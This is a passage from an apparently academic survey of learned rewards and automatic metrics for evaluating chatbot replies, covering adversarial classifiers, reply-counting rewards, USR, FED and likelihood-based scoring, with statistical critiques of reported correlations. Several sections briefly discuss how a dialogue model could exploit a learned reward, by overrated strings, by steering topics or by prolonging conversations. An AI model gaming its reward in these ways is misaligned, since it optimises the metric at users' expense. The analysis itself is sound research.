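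- *Ease of answering*, $f_1 = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_s \frac{1}{N_s} \log p(s \mid r)$. The sum runs over eight dull replies $s$, such as "I have no idea", and $N_s$ is the number of words in each. It is high if a dull reply is unlikely to come next.
- *Information flow*, $f_2 = -\log \cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}')$, where the vectors represent two consecutive messages by the same speaker. It is zero if the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge.
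- *Coherence*, $f_3 = \frac{1}{N_r}\log p(r \mid c) + \frac{1}{N_m}\log p(m \mid r)$, where $m$ is the message that $r$ answers. By Bayes' rule, the second half ranks the possible replies to a message in the same order as the association score from the previous section.

The probabilities come from networks trained on about 80 million pairs of subtitle lines, so the reward needs no ratings. The researchers chose the properties, the weights and the dull replies themselves.

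They let two copies of the chatbot talk to each other for up to five turns and trained it to raise the total reward. Three judges per item then compared the trained chatbot with an earlier one. It won 40% of the time and lost 36% on 500 single replies, and won 72% and lost 12% on 200 simulated conversations. This is good evidence that the training helped, but it doesn't show whether people prefer the higher-scoring of two replies, because nobody compared human ratings of replies with the rewards.

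The chatbot also sometimes got stuck in a loop in which the two copies kept asking each other's name and age. $f_2$ only compares a speaker's consecutive messages, so it does not penalize longer cycles. Li and colleagues conceded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good.

A year later, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, replaced the formulas with a classifier, a network trained to distinguish human replies from the chatbot's. The reward is the classifier's estimated probability that a reply is human. Training alternates between the two networks, with five classifier updates for each chatbot update. In the previous section's notation, the negatives now come from the policy, so the scorer's target changes whenever the chatbot does.

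With this reward alone, training broke down after a few hours. Once the classifier could recognise nearly all the chatbot's replies as machine-written, they all got a low reward, which gave the chatbot no information about how to improve. The researchers solved this by also training the chatbot directly on the human replies. Judges then preferred the chatbot to a baseline on 62% of 200 single replies, against 18% for the baseline, and on 72% of three-turn conversations, against 10%. As in 2016, the judges compared chatbots, and nobody tested the reward itself against ratings.

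Li and colleagues did test a second classifier of the same design on cases with known answers. For example, it should always separate human conversations from random messages, and it should do no better than chance when both sets are human. Over four such tests, its error rate differed from the expected value by an average of 0.19. When an ordinary chatbot drew its words at random according to their probabilities, the classifier confused human and chatbot replies 37% of the time, compared with 10% for the best chatbot trained on the new reward. Yet some of the randomly drawn replies were incoherent or ungrammatical.

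Other researchers had similar trouble. Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, trained a classifier on email replies, and it was right 62.5% of the time. It gave longer replies higher scores even when they made no sense. The researchers reported no evidence that a chatbot that fools the classifier would also do better with people. In *End-to-end Adversarial Learning for Generative Conversational Agents* (2017), the classifier was biased towards short answers instead. After a correction, it scored one of two chatbots higher on 62% of the test lines, and human voters preferred the same chatbot on 70%. This agreement is encouraging, but comparing only two chatbots is a weak test.

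Bruni and Fernández (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, asked both people and a classifier to tell real dialogue from generated dialogue. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), people were right on 64% to 68% of the excerpts, depending on the collection, and the classifier beat them on two of the three. Agreement between people and the classifier was very low, and Bruni and Fernández suspected that the classifier used patterns people don't notice. If so, a chatbot trained to fool it would learn to remove those patterns, which may make no difference to the user.

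### One point for each human reply

Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018) reviewed this work in *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents* and noted that it was unclear whether either reward correlated with human judgement. They proposed a simpler reward, which is the sum of the scores for one speaker's replies in a conversation. In a recorded conversation between speakers A and B, each of B's own replies scores +1, and each random reply put in its place scores −1.

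To train a network to predict this sum, they needed conversations with many different scores. They made them from PersonaChat, the collection on which MAUDE was also trained. For a conversation of $T$ turns, where a turn is a message from A and a reply from B, the procedure is:

1. For every $n$ from 0 to $T$, copy the conversation and replace B's first $n$ replies with random ones from other conversations.
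2. Label the copy with the score $(T - n) - n = T - 2n$.

A conversation of eight turns gives nine versions, with scores 8, 6, 4 and so on down to −8. In general, a conversation of $T$ turns gives $T + 1$ versions, so the total number of versions is the number of turns plus the number of conversations. The 17,877 training conversations have 131,431 turns, which makes 149,308 scored versions.

As with RUBER, nobody checks that a random reply is bad. In one example from a companion study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots Using Clustered Actions and Human-Likeness Rewards* (Cuayáhuitl, Choi and colleagues, 2019), A has just finished watching a horror movie and the random reply is "do you have any hobbies?" The reward deducts a point for this reply, although it would be acceptable in most small talk, and adds a point for every reply that B really gave, however dull.

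The score also depends on length. An untouched conversation of six turns gets 6 and an untouched one of eight turns gets 8, even if the shorter one is better.

### Why 25 sentences worked best

The predictor represents each sentence by the average of its 100-dimensional word vectors. A two-layer recurrent network reads these averages in order and outputs the predicted score. Averaging discards word order, so "the dog bit my uncle" and "my uncle bit the dog" have the same average. The predictor can learn whether two sentences share a topic, but it can't detect the shuffled words that MAUDE learned to penalise.

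Cuayáhuitl and colleagues trained separate networks on 1, 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50 sentences of each conversation, ten times for each length. The predictions correlated weakly with the correct scores at 1 and 3 sentences, moderately at 5 and strongly at 10 or more, and the correlation was highest at 25. They concluded that chatbots should use long histories.

Much of this pattern follows from how they made the labels. The score counts replies over the whole conversation, and a network that reads only part of it has to guess the rest. We can calculate how far even a perfect detector of random replies would get. Suppose all conversations have eight turns and the nine versions are equally common. If the detector reads only the last turn and finds a real reply, $n$ could be anything from 0 to 7, and the best guess is the average of those scores, which is 1. If it finds a random reply, $n$ must be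 8 and the score is −8. The correlation between these guesses and the true scores is 0.55. More turns narrow the possibilities:

| Turns the detector reads | Sentences | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.00 |

The same limits apply if the detector reads the first turns instead of the last. The task is even harder with a single sentence, because a random reply is an ordinary human sentence that only looks wrong next to the message before it. The test conversations average 7.8 turns, or about 16 sentences, so 25 sentences cover most of them completely and 50 add little except padding. The experiment shows that predicting a count over a conversation requires most of the conversation, but it does not test how much history a chatbot needs to choose its next reply.

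All these correlations are with labels that the procedure itself assigned, without any human ratings. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues nevertheless compared their result favourably with the 0.40 that Iulian Serban and colleagues had reported for a reward learned from crowd workers' ratings. Serban's 0.40 measures agreement with people, whereas a high correlation with the automatic labels shows only that the network can detect where the random replies stop.

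### A hundred agents and twenty candidates

People were first involved the following year, when Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots with the same reward in *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*. At each turn, a chatbot, or *agent*, takes B's place and chooses from 20 existing sentences, one of which is B's actual reply. It earns +1 for choosing that reply and −1 for any other. A's next message is the one in the recording, whatever the agent picks.

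The agent chooses a cluster of sentences rather than an individual candidate. The researchers had sorted all training sentences into 100 clusters by their average word vectors. If several candidates belong to the chosen cluster, the system picks one at random. With 19 randomly drawn competitors, the true reply often shares its cluster with another candidate, so even an agent that always chose the right cluster would get the true reply at most about 91% of the time.

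The researchers also sorted the conversations into 100 groups and trained one agent on each. Training used the exact rewards of +1 and −1, which the program could assign because it had the true reply. The learned predictor was used only after training, when all 100 agents played through the conversation and the predictor picked the agent whose version it scored highest. This is best-of-$n$ selection with $n = 100$.

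On 999 unseen conversations, this ensemble clearly beat both a single agent trained on all the data and Seq2Seq, an ordinary reply-generating network that the researchers used to choose among the same candidates.

| Source of B's replies | Average reward | True reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The human B | 7.78 | 100% |
| Ensemble of 100 agents | −2.89 | 31.7% |
| Seq2Seq | −5.70 | 13.2% |
| Single agent | −6.48 | 8.3% |
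| Random choice | −7.06 | 4.6% |

The two columns carry nearly the same information. If a source picks the true reply in a share $a$ of the turns, its average reward is about $7.78 \times (2a - 1)$, so it needs to pick the true reply half the time to reach zero. The ensemble's average of −2.85 corresponds to picking the true reply in about one turn in three, over six times as often as random choice.

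Cuayáhuitl and colleagues describe the policies as near human-like, but this applies only to conversations the agents had trained on. In the companion study, with three candidates per turn, 21 agents averaged 3.3 on training conversations and −1.3 on unseen ones, where random choice gave −2.6 and the human replies 7.6.

### Fifteen judges

For the human test, the researchers took 100 of the unseen conversations and produced five versions of each, one for each source in the table. Fifteen judges each read all 500 and rated whether each conversation was fluent, engaging and consistent, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). That makes $15 \times 500 \times 3 = 22{,}500$ ratings. For each of the three questions, the Pearson correlation between the conversations' average ratings and their rewards was between 0.90 and 0.91.

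This is far above the 0.46 that RUBER reached with the average of nine volunteers. However, it is unclear whether the human ratings were compared with the exact count of true replies or with the network's output. In the text, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues correlate the ratings with rewards "derived from our reward function", which suggests the exact count. In the figure caption they call them "predicted dialogue rewards", which suggests the network's output. They also added a little random noise to the reward axis to make the points easier to see. This favours the exact count, because points overlap when the values are whole numbers, but it is not conclusive.

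The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the reward, because only the network's output could serve in live conversations. The exact count is the strictest kind of reference-based metric, since a reply scores only if it is identical to the one B gave. But if the 0.90 refers to the network, the 100 conversations from the ensemble are a biased sample, because the network had already selected them for their high scores.

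The questions about fluency, engagingness and consistency also gave practically the same correlation, which is suspicious because MAUDE's correlations had varied widely from one quality to the next. Every sentence in the test came from a human, so the sources could hardly differ in how well they wrote. They differed in whether B's replies fitted A's messages, and the judges may have answered all three questions mainly on that basis.

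### How pooling can produce a correlation of 0.9

The 500 conversations include 100 in which every reply by B is genuine and 100 in which nearly every one is random. A judge can easily distinguish these two groups, and so can almost any metric. Including such extremes raises the correlation, even if the metric is useless for comparing conversations of similar quality.

Consider eight invented conversations, four bad and four good:

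| Conversation | Reward | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad 1 | −8 | 1.4 |
| Bad 2 | −8 | 2.2 |
| Bad 3 | −4 | 1.4 |
| Bad 4 | −4 | 2.2 |
| Good 1 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Good 2 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Good 3 | 8 | 3.8 |
| Good 4 | 8 | 4.6 |

The correlation between reward and rating is exactly zero within both the bad and the good conversations. Across all eight conversations, the products of the deviations add up to 57.6, and the squared deviations add up to 320 for the rewards and 12.8 for the ratings, so the Pearson correlation is $57.6/\sqrt{320 \times 12.8} = 0.90$.

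The general formula shows how little the figure depends on what happens inside the groups. Take two equally large groups whose means lie $\Delta$ within-group standard deviations apart on both scales, and let $\rho$ be the correlation within each group. Measured in those units, the gap between the means adds $\Delta^2/4$ to both the variance and the covariance, so the overall correlation is

$$r_P = \frac{\rho + \Delta^2/4}{1 + \Delta^2/4}$$

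In the example, the group means differ by 12 points of reward and 2.4 points of rating. The within-group standard deviations are 2 and 0.4, so both gaps are six standard deviations and the formula becomes $(\rho + 9)/10$. With no correlation inside the groups, the overall correlation is 0.90. Even if the reward ranked each group in reverse order, with $\rho = -1$, the overall correlation would still be 0.80.

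In the real test, only a fifth of the conversations were all-human. For groups of one fifth and four fifths, $\Delta^2/4$ becomes $0.16\,\Delta^2$, so the means must lie 7.5 standard deviations apart to give a correlation of 0.90 with no correlation within either group. The five sources nearly form two such groups. On average across all 999 test conversations, the human replies score 13.3 points above the mean of the other four sources, and this gap accounts for about 93% of the variance between the sources' average rewards.

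Averaging over the judges separates the groups more clearly because it shrinks the spread of ratings within each group. Suppose the conversations in each group truly differ with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a single judge's rating deviates from the true value with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 15 judges then has a within-group standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1/15} \approx 0.40$, as in the example. With one judge it would be 1.04, and the overall correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.72. Averaging is legitimate if the aim is to predict what people think on the whole, but it means the 0.90 is not comparable with ADEM's 0.436, which Lowe and colleagues measured against single ratings.

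*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined a 2019 machine translation contest in which 22 systems translated English into German, two of them far worse than the rest. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source text and needs no reference translation, correlated at 0.92 with human ratings of the systems, but at −0.01 when the two outliers were removed. The correlation for YiSi-1, a related metric that does use a reference, went from 0.99 to 0.92. Although the two metrics had similar correlations across all 22 systems, only YiSi-1 was informative about the remaining 20.

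Outliers can also hide agreement. For Gujarati-to-English translation, YiSi-2 scored a very poor system too highly, and its correlation rose from −0.57 to 0.82 when Mathur and colleagues removed that system. Dropping outliers therefore doesn't solve the problem, since it can exclude a metric's worst mistakes.

The reward of Cuayáhuitl and colleagues could be like YiSi-1 or like YiSi-2, and a pooled correlation of 0.90 is compatible with both. Computing the correlation separately for each source could show which it is. The ensemble's conversations would be the most informative, because they mix true and false choices in varying proportions. In the all-human conversations, the exact reward is the number of turns, so a correlation there could only reflect how judges feel about length. An even better test would be to check whether judges prefer the version with more true replies among the five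 versions of each conversation, since these have the same messages from A and the same number of turns.

Leaving aside the two extremes, the judges rated the ensemble above Seq2Seq and Seq2Seq above the single agent, which is the order of their rewards. The ensemble's lead over Seq2Seq was statistically significant on all three questions. This is some evidence for the reward, but three sources can come in only six orders, so a reward unrelated to quality would match the judges' order one time in six. The reward may well be a useful signal of whether replies fit their context. But the correlation of 0.90 can't establish that it distinguishes a decent conversation from a slightly better one, which training a chatbot requires once its replies are no longer absurd.

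### Why the agents could not game the reward

In this set-up, an agent has very little room to earn a high reward with bad replies, because it can only pick from 20 human sentences, one of which earns a point. It can't write its own sentences, so it can't find a strange string of words that a network happens to overrate. The conversation that people actually had gets the highest possible reward, so an agent that maximised the reward perfectly would reproduce B's side word for word, including its faults.

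Because A's messages are fixed, the chatbot also cannot raise its reward by steering the conversation towards subjects on which it scores well, as it might with a live user. Whatever it chooses, A's next message is the same and the next true reply is among the candidates, so each turn is close to a separate multiple-choice question.

The predictor is more vulnerable to error, because it picks the best of 100 versions and could pick one that it overrates. It works with averaged word vectors, so it may well overrate a version whose replies share A's subject but contradict each other. The damage is still limited, because every sentence is fluent and human, and the ensemble found the true reply far more often than the single agent did.

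The same restrictions make some of the reward's errors hard to notice. If a random reply has a 5% chance of suiting the context, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 19 wrong candidates is acceptable, and an agent that chooses it loses a point. This is harmless when the agent is being tested on picking B's exact words. But when a chatbot talks to a real user, its list of candidates doesn't include an original reply like B's, and a chatbot that generates free text under a learned reward isn't limited to sentences that people wrote.

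## Scoring replies with a language model's own probabilities

A language model can score replies without the artificial bad examples that RUBER, MAUDE and the reply-counting reward needed. It learns only to predict ordinary text, but it can assign a probability to any reply, usually a low one if the reply is ungrammatical or off-topic. Li and colleagues had already used such probabilities in the coherence part of their 2016 reward. By 2020 language models had improved greatly, and several groups tried using them as metrics.

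### From word probabilities to a score

A language model of the usual kind reads text from left to right and gives a probability to every possible next word. The probability of a reply $r$ with the words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is the product of these, and the average log-probability per word is

$$\ell(c, r) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Many papers report the *perplexity* $e^{-\ell}$ instead, which is low for predictable text.

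Suppose someone asks "Did you feed the cat?" The probabilities below are invented. (Real models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and also give a probability to ending the reply. The example ignores both.)

| Reply | Probability of each word | Total log-probability | Average per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| "Yes, this morning." | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | −3.91 | −1.30 |
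| "Yes, this piano." | 0.4, 0.1, 0.00001 | −14.73 | −4.91 |
| "She wouldn't touch the new food." | 0.05, 0.01, 0.05, 0.2, 0.05, 0.5 | −15.89 | −2.65 |

The total ranks the most informative reply below the nonsense about the piano, because every extra word lowers the total. The average puts those two replies in the right order but still ranks the one-word answer first.

Training with random negatives produces the score $\log p(r \mid c) - \log p(r)$, and a language model's total log-probability is only the first term. In the pharmacy example, the true closing time gets $\ln 0.40 \approx -0.92$ and the false one gets $\ln 0.10 \approx -2.30$, so likelihood breaks the tie, as long as most people give the right answer.

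Without the second term, the score no longer penalises common replies. "What did you do at the weekend?" has thousands of good answers, each with a tiny probability, and "Not much" may well be more probable than any of them. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) used this effect on purpose. Its scorer for suggested email replies, trained with random negatives, favoured long and specific ones, so the developers added $\alpha \log p(r)$ to encourage short, generic replies. With an ideal scorer, setting $\alpha = 1$ would recover exactly $\log p(r \mid c)$.

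### The parts of USR

*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) combines a likelihood score with scores learned from random negatives. Both kinds of score come from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained to fill in hidden words in a large amount of English text. Mehri and Eskenazi trained it further on the dialogue collection they wanted to evaluate.

The *masked-word score* is meant to measure whether a reply is understandable and natural. The program hides one word of the reply at a time, records the log-probability that RoBERTa assigns to the hidden word, and adds up these values. The published formula has a minus sign before the sum, which would give probable replies low scores and is presumably a mistake. RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of the gap, so a reply that repeats itself can score well. One example in the rating instructions is "i love tom brady . i love tom brady .", where RoBERTa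 can copy each hidden word from the other half.

The *retrieval scores* are estimates of the probability that a reply is real, made by RoBERTa after training on real replies and random negatives. One version is given the conversation and a fact that the reply should draw on, and the other is given only the fact. Mehri and Eskenazi intended these scores to show whether a reply maintains the context, uses the fact and is interesting. They expected dull replies to score about 0.5, because such replies are equally common among the real and random examples. This matches the formula for an ideal scorer, which gives exactly one half when $p(r \mid c) = p(r)$.

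### Ratings of 660 replies

To test USR, Mehri and Eskenazi took 60 contexts from Topical-Chat, in which people discuss given facts, and 60 from PersonaChat, in which each speaker plays a described character. Each Topical-Chat context had six replies (360 in total): the original, a new one written by a person, and four from a single network with different settings for choosing words. Each PersonaChat context had five (300 in total): the original, a new one written by a person, and three from different chatbots.

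Six dialogue researchers rated the replies, with three rating each one. They scored understandability and use of the fact each as 0 or 1, naturalness, interest and maintaining context each from 1 to 3, and overall quality from 1 to 5. The Pearson correlation between two raters' overall scores was 0.71 on Topical-Chat and 0.66 on PersonaChat. Under the noise model from the first section, a perfect metric would correlate above 0.9 with the average of three raters.

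Mehri and Eskenazi left the original replies out of the comparison because metrics such as METEOR use them as references. The table gives turn-level correlations with overall quality. The Spearman and Pearson labels follow the paper's main text, since the appendix swaps them for the same figures.

| Metric | Topical-Chat, Spearman | Topical-Chat, Pearson | PersonaChat, Spearman | PersonaChat, Pearson |
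|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 (word overlap) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Masked-word score | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Retrieval, conversation and fact | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Retrieval, fact only | 0.14 | 0.32 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| USR, combined | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

On PersonaChat, the masked-word likelihood score contributed almost nothing. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.08 on 240 replies, which is indistinguishable from zero, and it reached only 0.12 even for understandability, one of the two qualities it was designed to measure. USR's agreement with human judgements there came from the retrieval score, and the 0.48 that the paper's abstract gives for USR on PersonaChat is the figure for the retrieval score alone.

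On Topical-Chat, the parts matched their intended qualities better. The masked-word score correlated at 0.33 (Spearman) with both understandability and naturalness. The retrieval scores correlated at 0.37 with maintaining the context, 0.49 with interest and 0.45 with use of the fact. The fact-only score did best on use of the fact on Topical-Chat, but it correlated at −0.09 with the same quality on PersonaChat.

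### Where human ratings enter USR

Mehri and Eskenazi call USR unsupervised, but this is true only of its parts, which were trained without human ratings. To combine the parts, they fitted a regression that predicts the overall rating from the raters' five specific ratings, then fed the automatic scores into it in place of those ratings. They also chose the automatic score for each quality by checking which one agreed best with the raters, on the same replies as in the final test.

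The risk of overfitting is limited, because the regression has only about five weights and learned how people trade the qualities off against each other without seeing any automatic scores. The ratings still matter to the result, since on Topical-Chat only the combination of parts clearly beat METEOR. A plain average of the parts might have done equally well, but the paper does not report one. The best evidence for a metric without any ratings is therefore the retrieval score on PersonaChat, which is a newer version of RUBER's query score.

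At system level, USR had a Spearman correlation of 1.0 on both collections, so it ranked all five sources correctly on Topical-Chat and all four on PersonaChat. A random order of four sources would be right one time in 24. F-1 also ranked the PersonaChat sources perfectly, with a Pearson correlation of 0.996 against USR's 0.81, although it barely separates good single replies from bad ones. Mehri and Eskenazi show that always answering with the ten most common tokens in Topical-Chat (". i the , that a to it is of") gives an F-1 score 3.6 points higher than a trained network's.

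The perfect ranking on Topical-Chat also needed some luck. The new human replies averaged 4.80, and the four machine settings averaged 2.76, 2.40, 2.39 and 2.29. With 60 replies per setting, the order of the settings at 2.40 and 2.39 is almost a matter of chance.

Mehri and Eskenazi recommended using USR alongside human evaluation to tune chatbots during development. They warned that it might be unreliable for replies from a model too similar to the models USR is built from. Other researchers have since used it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which is a much harder test of the metric.

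### FED and the imagined next message

People are more likely to answer "That's really boring" after hearing something dull. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) applies this idea without needing a real user's response. Its FED metric (fine-grained evaluation of dialog) uses the language model DialoGPT to compute how probable such follow-ups would be. DialoGPT was trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit.

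For each quality, Mehri and Eskenazi wrote up to four positive follow-ups $p_i$ and between one and four negative ones $n_j$. With $\mathcal{D}$ for DialoGPT's log-likelihood, the score of a reply is

$$\text{FED}(c, r) = \sum_{i} \mathcal{D}(c + r,\, p_i) \;-\; \sum_{j} \mathcal{D}(c + r,\, n_j)$$

Suppose the quality is interest, with one follow-up of each kind. If the chatbot says that octopuses have three hearts, "Wow! Very interesting." might have a log-likelihood of −9 and "That's really boring." might have −12. The score is then $-9 - (-12) = 3$. If the chatbot had only said "Ok" and the values were −11 and −10, the score would be −1. To score a whole conversation, the formula uses the full conversation as the context and leaves out $r$. The overall score is the average of the scores for each quality.

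Mehri and Eskenazi tested FED on 124 conversations: 40 between a person and the chatbot Meena, 44 between a person and the chatbot Mitsuku, and 40 between two people. Five crowd workers rated each conversation on ten qualities and three of its replies on eight qualities each. They also gave an overall impression of each conversation and each reply. Across the 124 conversations and 372 replies, this makes 4,712 questions with five answers each. The table shows Spearman correlations for the largest DialoGPT model, which has 762 million parameters and started from the general language model GPT-2.

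| Single replies | Correlation | Whole conversations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.41 | Topic depth | 0.48 |
| Engaging | 0.32 | Diverse | 0.42 |
| Specific | 0.27 | Understanding the user | 0.31 |
| Fluent | 0.22 | Flexible | 0.29 |
| Semantically appropriate | 0.16 | Informative | 0.29 |
| Relevant | 0.15 | Likeable | 0.26 |
| Correct | 0.13 | Coherent | 0.25 |
| Understandable | 0.11 | Recovering from errors | 0.17 |
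| | | Inquisitive | 0.16 |
| | | Consistent | 0.12 |
| **Overall** | **0.21** | **Overall** | **0.44** |

One of the weak results is for relevance, the quality that matters most to people. It had the largest weight, at 18%, when Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression to the raters' overall impressions of single replies, but FED's correlation with it is only 0.15. They suggest that the weak results come from Reddit, where users react to boring posts but seldom remark that someone has contradicted themselves or is hard to understand.

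Even the 0.21 may be somewhat too high, because Mehri and Eskenazi adjusted the follow-ups slightly on ten of the conversations, using this same model. With the three other versions of DialoGPT they tried, the overall correlation on single replies was between 0.09 and 0.12. When Yeh and colleagues ran FED on the same data, they got 0.09 for replies and 0.32 for conversations.

Noisy ratings are probably not the cause, though the reported agreement of about 0.82 between raters overstates how closely they agreed. For each question, the researchers dropped the answer furthest from the mean if it was more than half a standard deviation away. Unless all the answers are the same, the furthest one is always more than half a standard deviation away, so the rule removed an answer whenever the five workers were not unanimous.

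### Complaints are more informative than praise

De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*, tested each of FED's follow-ups separately against the same ratings, using several language models. They chose a 400-million-parameter version of the chatbot BlenderBot. The complaints had an average correlation of 0.39 with ratings of single replies, compared with 0.24 for the praise. The correlation was 0.48 for "Not really relevant here" and 0.04 for "Wow! That's really cool!"

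The sign of these correlations is a bigger problem for FED than their size. De Bruyn and colleagues define a positive correlation to mean that ratings are lower when the follow-up is more probable. Complaints should therefore have positive correlations, but nearly all the praise does too. By this definition, people gave lower ratings to replies after which "I like you!" was more probable (0.31). One explanation is that any stock phrase becomes more probable when a conversation offers nothing specific to respond to. FED adds the praise terms, so with a model like BlenderBot they would partly cancel the useful signal from the complaints.

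De Bruyn and colleagues' own metric, FULL, uses five follow-ups, all complaints, and its score is high when they are improbable. Its scores had correlations of 0.51 with ratings of replies and 0.69 with ratings of conversations. However, the team chose the language model and the five complaints for their agreement with these same ratings, so the correlations are weak evidence of how FULL would do on new data. Many later metrics don't use follow-ups and instead prompt a large language model for a rating.

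### Longer conversations score higher

De Bruyn and colleagues also point out that FED computes the likelihood of the conversation and the follow-up together, which favours long conversations. If $\mathcal{D}$ sums log-likelihood over all the words, the conversation's own log-likelihood $L$ enters once for every follow-up and adds $(|p| - |n|)\,L$ to the score, where $|p|$ and $|n|$ are the numbers of positive and negative follow-ups. For coherence, FED uses three negative follow-ups and no positive ones, so this term is $-3L$. Since $L$ is negative and falls with every message, the term raises the coherence score as the conversation gets longer, regardless of content. FULL avoids this by counting only the words of the follow-up.

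Length also explains much of the agreement between language models and people that Nedelchev, Lehmann and Usbeck (2020) found in *Language Model Transformers as Evaluators for Open-domain Dialogues*. They used 2,154 conversations from ConvAI1 and 2,237 from ConvAI2, two chatbot competitions in which people rated each conversation after taking part in it. For the language models GPT-2 and XLNet, they averaged the probabilities of the words in each message, given the message before, and added up these averages over the conversation. For BERT, which had been trained to tell real pairs of consecutive sentences from random ones, they added up its estimates that each message really followed the last.

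| Score, summed over the conversation | ConvAI1, Spearman | ConvAI2, Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| XLNet | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2, probability of its most likely word | 0.26 | 0.48 |

The Pearson correlations were lower, at most 0.23. Larger versions of the models did hardly any better.

When Nedelchev and colleagues averaged the message scores instead of adding them up, the correlations almost vanished. A sum of positive scores grows with every message. A conversation of 6 messages with an average word probability of 0.3 scores 1.8, and one of 20 messages with an average of 0.2 scores 4.0, even though its words are less predictable.

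The last row of the table supports the same explanation. The score there uses the probability of the word GPT-2 rated most probable at each step, instead of the probability of the word actually used, and it agreed better with human judgements. Nedelchev and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-2 could have written better replies than the competing chatbots. But a score that ignores how probable the actual words were may do well because it is closer to a count of messages. Nedelchev and colleagues did not report how well a plain message count would have done, which would have settled the question.

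Conversation length did indicate quality in this data, because people broke off conversations with chatbots that repeated themselves or failed to answer, and gave them low ratings. But using a sum like this as a reward would encourage a chatbot to keep the user talking.

### The likelihood trap

If a score measures quality, the highest-scoring text should be good. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues tested this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) by having GPT-2 continue web documents in several ways. *Greedy* generation always takes the most probable next token. *Beam search* keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones, so it comes closer to the most probable text overall.

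| Source of text | Perplexity | Average log-probability per token | Passages that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | −2.52 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | −0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | −0.39 | 28.94% |

The machine text has a far higher likelihood than what people wrote, yet much of it repeats the same phrase over and over. For most phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tried, even randomly chosen ones, the probability of the phrase rose with each repetition. A likelihood score would therefore rate the tenth copy of a sentence higher than the first.

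The same experiments also showed the preference for short text. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately and write nothing. Total log-probability causes this, as in the example about the cat. Averaging per token removes the effect but makes loops score better, because each highly predictable repeat raises the average.

Other studies document the preference for common words and replies. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that greedy and beam search use frequent words too often and rare ones too seldom. The most likely next token had already occurred in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the real next token. In dialogue, Kannan and Vinyals noticed that their email model's most common replies were ones like "Thank you!" and "Yes!". They ranked 100 generated replies to each of 100 emails by likelihood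 and by their classifier's score. Among replies of the same length, the two rankings were unrelated (average Spearman correlation −0.02), so likelihood and a real-versus-generated classifier measure quite different things.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, had 146 crowd workers rate 100 GPT-2 continuations with widely varying likelihoods. Ratings rose with the total log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the *likelihood trap*. In one of their examples, a sensible continuation of a sentence about the Atlanta Falcons football team has a log-probability of −74, while one that mostly copies the sentence has −14. In another, gibberish has −229, a sensible continuation −86 and a repetitive one −23.

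Likelihood can thus agree with human judgements on ordinary samples and still be a poor thing to maximise. Less than 0.5% of the texts that GPT-2 produced by random sampling lay beyond the turning point, so a test on such samples would hardly detect the drop in quality there. A search for the highest score leads directly to those texts. Zhang and colleagues tried discarding everything above the turning point and favouring high likelihood below it, but this still worked worse than ordinary methods that pick one token at a time.

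The trap is less severe for short replies, since one or two sentences leave little room for a loop. In the Topical-Chat ratings for USR, greedy replies averaged 2.76 out of 5, while replies generated with some randomness averaged 2.29 to 2.40. However, Mehri and Eskenazi had not tuned the random settings.

Better language models may not remove the problem. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that it arises because people avoid stating the obvious when they talk, so good text is never the most predictable text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) emphasises the training data more. Across five datasets, models repeated themselves more when their training text was more repetitive, and a training method called repetition dropout reduced this substantially. The two explanations are compatible, since the first covers dull text as well as repetition. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which studies language models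 that transcribe scanned documents, still treats endless repetition as a practical problem. It attributes the repetition to a combination of the training objective, the network's internal representations and the method of choosing words.

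## How well the metrics hold up on new data

The papers that introduced RUBER, MAUDE, USR and FED each tested their metric on ratings chosen for that paper. To see how well such results hold on other data, Yeh and colleagues ran 23 metrics on ten rated datasets. They used the published version of each metric where there was one. RUBER had none, so they trained it on DailyDialog. Their version of USR was trained on Topical-Chat, and their version of MAUDE on PersonaChat.

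### Twenty-three metrics on ten datasets

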